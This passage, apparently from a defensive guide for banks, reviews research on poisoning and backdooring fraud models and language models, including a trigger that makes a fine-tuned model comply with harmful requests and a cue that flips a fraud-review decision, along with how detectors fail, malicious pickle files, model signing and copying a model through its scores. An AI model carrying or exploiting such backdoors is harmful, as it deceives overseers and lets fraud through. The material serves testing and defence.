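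The calculated trigger helped against the neural network but gave no advantage against XGBoost. A bank that uses boosted trees can therefore start its tests with simple triggers, as long as it tries several. The common-value trigger may have failed on the census data because too many unpoisoned records resembled it.

The card-payment results need more careful interpretation. In the table, the attacker's target is "fraud", so the trigger causes genuine payments to be blocked, which could help a saboteur but not a thief. At a 2% poisoning rate, the poisoned records also outnumber the real frauds by more than ten to one.

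Tajalli and colleagues also report success rates of about 99.9% when the target is "legitimate", which is what a thief would want. But 99.8% of the data is legitimate, so a model could classify nearly all of it that way without any backdoor. The attack picks the records to poison at random, so at a rate of 1%, only about five of the roughly 2,850 poisoned records would originally have been frauds, and the model would have had few examples in which the trigger outweighed signs of fraud. The contractor at the example bank avoids this problem by copying only frauds. A tester should measure success only on frauds that the clean model blocks.

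An attacker may not need to see all the data. CatBack had access to only 10% of it and succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on card payments, but between 52% and 83% of the time on the much smaller bank-marketing dataset. The researchers also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building models. The attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts on each of five datasets, and the service gave no warning about the data or the backdoor.

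The experiments show that models can learn such triggers, but not that a thief could carry out the attack at a till. CatBack can alter any field, including the disguised ones in the card data. To test that, a bank would have to repeat the experiments with only the fields that an accomplice controls.

### Language models and the 250 documents

Banks also use language models, for example to read customers' emails. Developers first pretrain such a model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who publishes text on the web may contribute to the pretraining data.

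Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a model's training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text.

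Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. When the trigger appeared in a prompt, a backdoored model produced gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

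The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet backdooring them took no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. So a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own emails can't count on a large number of clean examples to dilute a few poisoned ones.

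The researchers also tested similar triggers and found that they rarely set off the backdoor. This is a useful third measure for financial models too, because staff are more likely to notice if, for example, every florist purchase at night gets through.

The study has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn and would be obvious to anyone using the model. The researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training developers normally give a model before release, and in one experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 also does not apply to fraud or credit models. In the insurance study, a few records were enough for one pair of models, while 1,000 were too few for the other pair.

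### A backdoored fraud-review decision

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a backdoor in Jev, a decision-making model from the company TypeSafe. Jev reads a description of a situation and returns an answer from a fixed list, with probabilities, instead of writing text. In the paper's example, a new account makes several large transfers to unfamiliar recipients, and the model recommends a fraud review with a probability of 0.87. When the letters "cf" are added to the start of the same description, it decides against a review with a probability of 0.94.

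That example illustrates the danger, but the researchers measured the attack on a different task, sending customers' support requests to the right team. They used NanoJev, a small open model that works in a similar way, and trained it on 1,000 clean examples plus 50 or 100 poisoned ones, in which the trigger made "billing" the correct answer. Other examples paired the trigger with correct labels so that it would not affect the model's other tasks. The table shows how often the trigger sent a request to billing.

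| Training method | Poisoning rate | Trigger "cf" | Trigger "james bond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 5% | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| Labelled examples | 10% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 5% | 82.8% | 98.2% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 10% | 96.4% | 100% |

Only 375 of the clean examples concerned support requests, so the 50 poisoned ones equalled 13% of that number. The test was also small, with 75 support requests.

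Accuracy on clean inputs rose from 84% to between 90% and 94%, because the training that planted the backdoor also taught the model its tasks. A customer who compared the two versions would prefer the backdoored one. The study does not report results for a model trained the same way without the poisoned data, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have been higher without the backdoor.

Attackers can present triggers to a model more easily in text than they can present most triggers in tables. A thief who can't change a card's history can still type a name into a payment reference. If a bank passes that reference to a language model, the name could be the trigger.

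### What outsiders, employees and suppliers could each do

An outsider can usually only supply records, and the bank decides how to label them. If the trigger were a flower purchase at half past four in the morning, a gang could make one every day with its own cards, and the bank would correctly label these payments genuine. But the model would already give most of them low fraud scores, so training on them would do little to teach it that the trigger outweighs signs of fraud. To teach it that, the gang would need frauds with the trigger to get past the current model and go unreported. Outsiders have a better chance with language models because they can publish 250 documents, though they can't make a developer use them.

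Insurance brokers and local branches have more influence because they submit many customers' records. Kühlem and colleagues suggest that a broker might plant a backdoor to get certain customers cheaper premiums and so earn more in sales bonuses. They consider the risk from outsiders relatively low in the cases they studied, since getting records into the training data is probably harder than designing them.

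An employee or contractor who prepares the data can alter both fields and labels, which lets them create the contrast between copies and originals that an outsider can't. A developer can also alter the training code. Both may know which fields the model uses and when the bank retrains it. Someone still has to submit a payment containing the trigger, and that payment must also satisfy the bank's hand-written rules, which the backdoor doesn't affect.

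A model supplier can use all three routes and also writes the model's accuracy report. One backdoor could work at every bank that buys the same version. The supplier may also be a victim, if it has a dishonest employee or builds on a model that someone else has tampered with. According to Wang and colleagues, the public model behind NanoJev had more than 900 downloads in a month. A supplier may know less than a bank's staff about how the bank prepares its inputs, so its best trigger would be one that most customers' systems pass on unchanged, such as a word in a text field.

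## Can testing find a backdoor?

A trigger that occurs by chance once in 100,000 records will probably be missing from a test set of 50,000. The probability that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%.

If it does appear and the model gets that record wrong, accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

The florist trigger at the example bank is far rarer, occurring by chance about once in 2.5 million payments. A test set of 50,000 therefore has a 2% chance of containing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the bank would need about 7.5 million payments, more than six years' worth.

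A tester with a copy of the model could search for the trigger by trying combinations of values. Suppose the model uses 30 fields with 20 possible values each. A computer can take a fraudulent transaction that the model blocks and try all of the about 32 million ways to set three fields, but there are 4.4 billion ways to set four. The results are also hard to interpret, because many combinations lower a fraud score for good reasons, such as a small purchase at a shop that the customer visits every week.

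Specialised methods look for other traces of a backdoor:

| Method | What the tester needs | Does it suit boosted trees? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for unusual groups | Training data, and for some versions the network's internals | Only the versions that use the raw fields |
| Reconstruct the trigger | The model and some clean records | Yes, by trying values, but not by gradient |
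| Compare internal activations | The network's weights and some clean records | No, because trees have no activations |
| Classify models as clean or tampered | The model and many examples of both kinds | In principle |

### Searching the training data

A model can learn a trigger only if the poisoned records have something in common. Spectral Signatures, a method from image research, looks for that common element inside a neural network:

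1. Run every training record through the network and save its activations, the numbers that one of the later layers produces.
2. Find the direction v in which the activations vary most.
3. Give each record the score sᵢ = (v · (hᵢ − h̄))², where hᵢ stands for its activations and h̄ for the average.
4. Remove the records with the highest scores and retrain.

Poisoned records tend to score highly because the network responds to the trigger in much the same way each time.

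This was the most successful of the three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tried on tabular data. In most tests, poisoned and clean records formed clearly separate groups. The method failed on a physics dataset, where the trigger's values pushed even a clean model towards the attacker's class. It also mostly failed when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and built the trigger from values common in the target class. On forest data, the poisoned records still stood out under this attack, but clean records of another class showed a similar pattern, so a tester could have raised a false alarm.

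Tajalli and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures with the true poisoning rate, which no bank would know. It still failed to remove the poisoned records in more than 75% of cases. It also deleted many clean records, which made the model less accurate.

They also tried two general methods for finding unusual records, which need only the data. On census data with 520 poisoned records among about 26,000, Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, all of them clean. Picking 520 records at random would have found about ten poisoned ones. The other method, DBSCAN, flagged 56% of the clean records but only 18% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned records looked more ordinary than the clean ones, probably because the attack penalises records that differ from the most common values.

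A bank can add checks that suit its own data. Each of the contractor's 100 copies matches a known fraud in all but three fields and has the opposite label, so a program that looks for such pairs would find them. A more careful attacker would vary the other fields too, but that makes the attack harder. In the insurance experiments by Kühlem and colleagues, varied records never produced a working trigger in the boosted trees that detected fraud.

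### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse needs no training data from the supplier. For each decision the model can make, it searches for the smallest change that forces most records to that decision. A trigger is a shortcut, so the change for the attacker's decision should be unusually small. If dₖ is the size of the change for decision k, the method calculates

score = |dₖ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

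where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A score above 2 counts as suspicious.

Tajalli and colleagues report that the method missed every backdoor, with scores near 0.67 for most models. But the formula always gives 0.67 on data with two classes, however small the trigger is. Two numbers are equally far from their midpoint, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) equals that distance and the score is 1/1.4826. Eleven of their twelve tampered two-class models scored between 0.66 and 0.68, including all three card-fraud models. The test was therefore unsuitable for a model that only approves or blocks, and its results are weak evidence of how hard the attack is to detect.

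The method also failed on the forest data, which was a fair test because it has seven classes. The highest score for a tampered model was 1.5, while one clean model scored 1.9.

Pleiter and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes. They instead tried every plausible value of each field and watched how the predictions changed. This can find a single-field trigger if that field normally has little effect on the predictions. It works badly for important fields, because they can determine the prediction in a clean model too. On loan data, setting the borrower's risk grade to one particular value made a clean model predict the same class more than 90% of the time. A tester would probably report the grade as the trigger and miss a real trigger that combines two fields.

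Other kinds of model raise the same difficulty. *DISTIL* (2025), a paper on image models, warns that reconstruction can misidentify an ordinary evasion attack as a trigger. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a language model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". The phrase works much like a trigger but is harmless, so a tester needs some idea of which hidden behaviour would hurt the bank.

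### Comparing activations

A network may process a record with a trigger differently from an ordinary one, even if it makes the same decision on both. Tajalli and colleagues also tested Beatrix, which measures how activations vary together and looks for a class whose pattern differs from the others. It missed every backdoor, but its two-class results are almost certainly uninformative for the same reason as before. Beatrix reports the logarithm of its score, and eleven of the twelve two-class models got −0.394, which is the logarithm of 0.6745.

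Researchers can clearly see a trigger's effects in a language model if they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the phrase from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. But switching off most of those features rarely stopped the backdoor, so a feature that detects the backdoor well may not help remove it.

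A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to decide what counts as abnormal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers use some of the same components that process ordinary French and German, so a search for unfamiliar activity could miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined one of the same models and found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's usual representation of language. A defence that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

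Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, have done better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected that a backdoor was about to act with a ROC AUC above 0.99, and some of those probes had not been trained on the trigger. The researchers had planted the backdoors, so the figure may not hold for one planted by a criminal.

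### Classifying models as clean or tampered

A tester can also train many models, plant backdoors in half of them and teach a classifier to tell the two groups apart. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, set research teams this task. Each detector took a trained model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor.

The example bank could do the same for its fraud model, since boosted trees take little compute to train. It might make 100 clean and 100 tampered versions and compare how often they split on each field, or how much their most extreme branches lower the score. The tabular studies did not try this. The classifier's error rate would hold only for models built and attacked like those in its training set, so the bank would have to include many kinds of trigger in that set.

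False alarms matter because tampered models are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector finds 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would raise about 50 false alarms and find at most one real backdoor. A bank should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the supplier is dishonest.

### Pruning and retraining

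Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. The tester runs clean records through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and trains the remaining ones on clean data. The deletion is meant to remove any neurons that respond only to the trigger.

Pleiter and colleagues tested pruning on a backdoored transformer trained on forest data. Removing half of the neurons in the relevant layers reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%. After further training on clean records, accuracy recovered to 92.1% and the attack's success rate rose to 4.2%. The researchers could measure the success rate as they pruned, but a bank that doesn't know the trigger couldn't, so it wouldn't know when to stop pruning.

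Tajalli and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the neurons in two transformers. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after pruning and retraining.

| Data | FT-Transformer | SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 25.4% | 84.3% |
| Bank marketing | 23.3% | 100.0% |
| Card payments | 0.2% | 91.5% |
| Particle physics | 64.0% | 77.7% |

On the same card payments, pruning almost eliminated the backdoor in one network but left it working in the other. The trigger in these tests made payments look fraudulent, so the results don't show whether pruning would remove a backdoor that hides fraud.

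Ordinary retraining is just as unreliable. Tajalli and colleagues changed a quarter of the columns to imitate customers' changing habits, then retrained the models. The trigger's success rate on census data fell to 19% in TabNet but was 99% in SAINT.

Boosted trees have no neurons to prune, but a bank can usually retrain them from scratch. If it uses clean data and code, the new model will have no backdoor, but it is hard to be sure that the data and code are clean.

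### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the model's accuracy on held-back data and finds nothing wrong. The company then secretly charges applicants to tell them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them.

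Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ the company's version, with decisions written as +1 and −1. The company also holds a secret key. With it, the company can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that a computer can run in a reasonable time, the difference

|P(D flags h̃) − P(D flags h)|

is too small to be useful. "Reasonable time" has a technical meaning: the time must not grow faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The tester may know exactly how the attack works but doesn't have the key.

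The paper proves this for two levels of access. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs and see decisions. The proof covers any classifier and assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model returns the attacker's decision instead of the normal one. Without the key, finding a single input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature.

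In the white-box version, the tester can also see the weights and the training data. This proof covers only particular networks, such as those of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ),

where the training program draws the numbers gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ. The attacker trains on honest data with the prescribed method but draws the gᵢ from a distribution that hides the key. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, and so the decision. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, on which some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies. A similar proof for another simple network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern in a few columns of noisy data.

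The theorem shows what a skilled supplier could do, but not that any supplier has done it. The white-box proof doesn't cover boosted trees, or networks whose layers are all trained in the ordinary way. In the black-box version, anyone who reads the model's code could notice the signature check, even if they couldn't use it. The input also needs room for a signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. The cents of a payment hold fewer than seven bits, though a free-text field has far more room.

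The theorem also does not explain why the tabular backdoors escaped detection. The attackers in those experiments poisoned data, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think such attacks would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The backdoors escaped detection because the tests were weak or unsuitable.

The paper also examines some remedies. Further training may not help, because an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it makes the same decisions but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. The bank might notice, though, that training had no effect. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, but too much noise makes the model useless. A supplier who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that still works.

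### Later replies to the theorem

A bank can sometimes remove a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their methods work only by sending inputs to the model and using its answers.

A simplified version works for a quantity that follows a linear formula f, as an insurer's expected claims might. To find f(x) for a suspicious application x, the insurer picks a random record r and uses the fact that

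f(x) = f(r) + f(x − r).

The insurer queries the model on a random record r and on x − r, then adds the answers. Neither record contains the trigger, because the random numbers break it up. If the model is right on 90% of ordinary records, both answers are right at least 80% of the time, so the insurer can repeat the process with different random records and take the median. The published method chooses the random records more carefully, so that each one looks like a typical customer. This can work where added noise fails because an attacker can corrupt every answer near x, but can't corrupt the answers for typical customers without ruining the model's accuracy.

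The paper's guarantee covers data whose true pattern is close to a linear or polynomial formula, or belongs to a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. Card fraud may not fit any of these. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy, which is a poor measure when fraud is rare. The method looks more promising for setting insurance prices than for blocking payments. Its inventors describe their results as preliminary.

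Another reply concerns attackers who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model has to learn from labelled examples which rule triggers its backdoor. If an ordinary training program can learn the rule from 100 examples, a defender with 100 similar examples can run the same program and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the poisoned model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

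The two theorems don't conflict. Kaneko's proof covers the contractor who adds records to the bank's data, but not a supplier who tampers with the weights or the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger. Before an attack, the bank has no examples that it can recognise as containing the trigger. Afterwards, investigators may have dozens of missed frauds, which they could use to work out the trigger and block it.

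### Scanners for language models

Microsoft published one of the most practical tools in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works as follows:

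1. It gives the model the special markers that structure a chat, with no question, and collects the text that comes out. This often includes fragments of the poisoned data.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from that text.
3. It scores each phrase by how strongly it draws the model's attention away from the rest of a prompt, and by how predictable it makes the output.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

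The scanner needs the model's weights, but no further training and no gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected backdoors in 36 of 41 models (88%) whose trigger produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code, which is harder because the output varies.

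Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A bank that scans hundreds of models needs a better estimate.

Microsoft found that part of a trigger, sometimes a single word fragment, often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Whether this works may depend on how the attacker trained the model, since Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to their triggers rarely worked. An attacker could train a model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

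*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model will reveal its own poisoned data. The test model's backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone are harder to find, although the test covered only random generation and not Microsoft's complete scanner.

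A bank should also check that the scanner suits its model. A decision model such as Jev chooses from a fixed list of answers, so it produces no text that the scanner could search for memorised examples. For a model that writes text, Microsoft recommends combining the scanner with other defences.

If a scan finds a backdoor, ordinary safety training may not remove it. Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a more specialised method, which trains the model to behave well while its internal activations are under attack, has removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. If a bank can choose another model, replacing the suspect one is probably better.

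### What a buyer can do without seeing inside the model

A bank that uses a model on a supplier's servers can't prune the model or scan its weights, but it can still limit what a backdoor could do.

The most thorough option is to train a replacement on the bank's own records. This removes anything the supplier hid, but also loses what the supplier's model learned from other banks. If the contract allows it, the bank could instead score its past payments with the supplier's model and train a copy on those scores. The copy probably wouldn't learn the trigger, which hardly ever occurs in past payments. But it might learn to favour customers on a secret list if they appear often in the data. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the experiments on retraining give little reason to rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

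A cheaper option is to run a second model alongside the first and investigate payments that the supplier's model approves and the second would block. Suppose there are normally 80 such disagreements a month. A gang then makes 100 payments with the florist trigger. If the second model would block 70% of them, as the clean model did in the earlier example, the number of disagreements rises to 150. Investigators would also see that 70 of them were florist purchases before dawn. This works only if the second model doesn't share the backdoor, so it needs different training data and, for a language model, a different base model.

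The bank can also restrict what the model decides alone. A hand-written limit on spending from a new device applies whatever score the model gives. For loans, a lender could send a random 5% of approvals to a person who checks the applicant's income and identity independently. If a gang used a trigger to get 60 loans approved, the chance that at least one went to a reviewer would be 95%. The same policy would be impractical for card payments, because the example bank would need to review about 5,000 a month.

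Cleaning up inputs can break some triggers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax office whose supplier hides a trigger in how a taxpayer writes an address, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". If the tax office converts every address to a standard form before scoring, that trigger disappears. A bank can do the same with merchant names and payment references, although a supplier who knows the cleaning rules can choose a trigger that survives them.

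The bank should also ask the supplier for evidence:

- where the training data came from, and who could change the labels
- which outside models the supplier built on, and how it checked them
- the results of tests with deliberately planted backdoors, including the ones the testers missed
- for a language model, the results of a scan of the exact version the bank will use

Such evidence is most useful when the supplier is honest but someone may have tampered with its work. A dishonest supplier could invent the results, so for important models the bank should ask for an independent auditor who can see the data, code and weights. The auditor could repeat the training with random numbers that the bank supplies and check that the result matches the delivered model. Using the bank's random numbers would deal with the attack in the white-box theorem. An exact match is realistic for boosted trees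 but harder for large networks, where small differences in calculation can change the weights. Repeating the training would reproduce any backdoor that came from poisoned data, so the auditor has to examine the records as well.

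## What does a penetration test check that a simulated attack on the model does not?

A penetration test checks whether an attacker could get the access that a simulated attack gives testers at the start, such as a copy of the fraud model or the ability to change labels or run thousands of queries.

A clerk at the example bank who relabelled 20 gift-card frauds cost it an extra €10,000 a month. That figure holds only if the clerk could make the changes. A penetration tester would log in with a clerk's account and try to make them. If the labelling tool requires a second person's approval, the clerk needs an accomplice, which makes the attack much harder to carry out even though the model is just as easy to poison.

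A penetration test can also lead the bank to set a stricter limit on successful attacks. The bank's test plan allows more successful attacks by a former employee with a copy of the model than by an ordinary thief, because the bank thinks model theft is rare. If penetration testers copy the model within an afternoon, that judgement was wrong and the bank should lower the limit for attackers who have a copy.

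Testers can start from outside the bank, from an ordinary employee's account or from a supplier's account. For AI systems, it makes sense to spend much of the time on the inside accounts, because poisoning and backdoor attacks usually require inside access.

### From the data feed to the blocked payment

| Part of the fraud system | What testers try | Control they are checking |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Send false records in the name of the card-terminal company | Proof of the sender's identity, comparison with the sender's totals |
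| Labelling tool | Relabel frauds from a clerk's account | Second approval, a log of changes |
| Notebooks | Find passwords and use them to reach other systems | No stored passwords, narrow permissions |
| Training jobs | Change the code before the next run | Code review, separate accounts for writing and releasing code |
| Store of released models | Replace the approved model | Signature check before loading |
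| Scoring interface | Send long runs of similar payments | Limits on queries, answers without detailed scores |
| Logs | Read scores and customer data, or delete entries | Restricted access, a copy that nobody can alter |
| Rules that act on the score | Raise the blocking threshold or exempt a merchant | Second approval, an alert to the fraud team |

Serious break-ins often combine several small weaknesses. Suppose the testers have a data scientist's account and find the training job's password in a notebook, a document in which data scientists write and run code. The training job has permission to write to the model store, and the scoring server automatically loads the newest model there. The testers can now replace the model and decide which payments the bank approves, without any knowledge of machine learning.

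Removing the password, narrowing the training job's permissions or requiring approval for new models would have stopped the attack. The report should describe the whole chain, because a manager who sees only "password in notebook" may treat it as a minor fault.

Brauchler (2026), in *AI Security in Financial Services*, writes that testers at the security firm NCC Group regularly see AI systems that keep passwords or keys for other applications and have broader permissions than they need. The firm sells penetration tests and gives no counts, so this is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how common it is.

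BaFin recommends recording an AI system's relevant outputs and the calls to its interface, which helps investigators reconstruct an attack. These logs need protection, because an attacker could use a log of every payment and its exact score to train a copy of the model.

### Model files that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, is the best-known format for model files that can run code. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. These instructions can import and call functions, so loading a pickle file from an untrusted source is much like running a program from that source.

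*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier discoveries of malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Some stole passwords, and others gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The code in such a file would run with the permissions of the bank system that loaded it. The model in the file might still work perfectly, so neither validating it nor searching its parameters for backdoors would reveal the malicious code.

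Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second study covers only new repositories, so the two figures don't show how quickly pickle use is declining.

The safest control is to accept only formats that store data and no code, such as Safetensors. Another is a restricted loader, which lets a file call only approved functions. PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, has used one by default since late 2024. But Kellas and colleagues found that this loader rejected a model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they examined, and some software disables it so that such models will load.

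A bank can also scan files before opening them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in tests by Qin and colleagues. Another scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms, but it couldn't process about 30% of the files and missed every example of one new attack, which hides the function the file will call.

The researchers' scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Because they built both the scanner and the benchmark, a bank should wait for independent results before relying on DITTO alone.

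To test these controls, a penetration tester can prepare a harmless file that writes one line to a log when loaded. The tester then tries to get a notebook, a training job and the scoring server to load it. If the line appears for any of them, an attacker's code would have run there too.

### Unsigned and swapped models

A model file that runs no code can still be the wrong model. A publisher can guard against this by computing a checksum for each file and signing the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are unchanged. A checksum alone is weaker, because an intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace a checksum stored beside it, but can't produce a new signature without the secret key.

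Google (2025) supports signing models because people can't judge a model by looking at its weights. Signing also suits banks where one team trains a model and another puts it into use. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, gives this division as a reason for signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for these signatures. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

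Signatures protect a bank only if its servers check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing this check when a server downloads a model is still a manual task. Penetration testers can find out whether the bank does it by putting four substitutes in a copy of the model store:

- a model with no signature
- a model signed with the wrong key
- the approved model with an altered settings file
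- an older model that the bank itself signed

The server should refuse all four. The altered settings file will get through if the bank signed only the model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that attackers can then change the surrounding code, templates and settings. According to the paper, signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack it describes. For the fraud model, the release includes the code that computes card histories and the file that holds the threshold.

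The older model will pass any signature check because its signature is genuine. An attacker might prefer it because it has a weakness that the bank has since fixed. The server therefore also needs a list of the versions it may load. BaFin suggests that firms' procedures cover deactivating old versions.

A developer's signature also doesn't cover changes that someone makes to the model after it is signed. Many people run language models in a compressed form, often prepared by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of compressed models. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and check that the result was identical. This doesn't mean anyone had tampered with the models. In a small trial, the researchers worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

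The person who compresses a model can sign the result, but the signature will be valid even if they added a backdoor. A bank can avoid this problem by doing the compression itself, starting from the developer's signed model.

### Open-source packages and records of origin

The bank's training job also runs open-source packages, each with the job's permissions. An attacker who compromises one can read the training data or change the finished model. An attacker can also publish a new package under the same name as one of the bank's internal packages, such as "card-history", and a badly configured installer may fetch the public version.

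Penetration testers can use a harmless package on a test registry to check whether the installer accepts only fixed versions with known checksums, from sources the bank has approved. They should also check whether the training job can connect to the internet, because without a connection a malicious package has no easy way to send data out.

Suppliers can provide several records of where software and models came from:

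| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who signed the files, and that they are unchanged since | Whether the signer's model is safe |
| Build provenance | Which system built the software, with what instructions, settings and packages | How the finished software reached the bank |
| Software bill of materials | Which components the software contains | Whether a component is malicious, and who distributed it |
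| List of training data | Which datasets the supplier says it used | Whether the list is complete and the data clean |

The entries for build provenance draw on *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that none of the first three records shows which registry distributed a package. A bank would need that information to notice that "card-history" came from the public registry.

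Records of training data are scarce. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face have declared training datasets, and 29.6% have a named base model. *Sentry* (2025) argues for checking the integrity of datasets as well as models at every step. Those checks would also cover the files that the bank's contractor prepares.

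Developers don't seem to use even the warnings they have. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, and found references to 3,757 of them. They found no check of a model's origin among the recurring ways programmers used these models. Some flags may be false alarms, and public code may be written less carefully than a bank's. Still, the bank's testers should search its code for flagged models, which takes little effort.

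### Copying the model through its answers

FS-ISAC counts unauthorised access, copying and removal of a model as model theft. The simplest method is to download the model file, so testers should try that first. If the file is well protected, an attacker may still be able to copy the model by sending it payments and studying the scores it returns.

With a logistic regression, the calculation is short. If p is the fraud score, then

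ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The attacker knows p and the fields x, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 30 fields has 31 unknowns, so 31 suitably different payments are enough to solve for them. Boosted trees don't reduce to one such formula, but an attacker can train an imitation on their scores, as Nassiri and colleagues did before attacking XGBoost.

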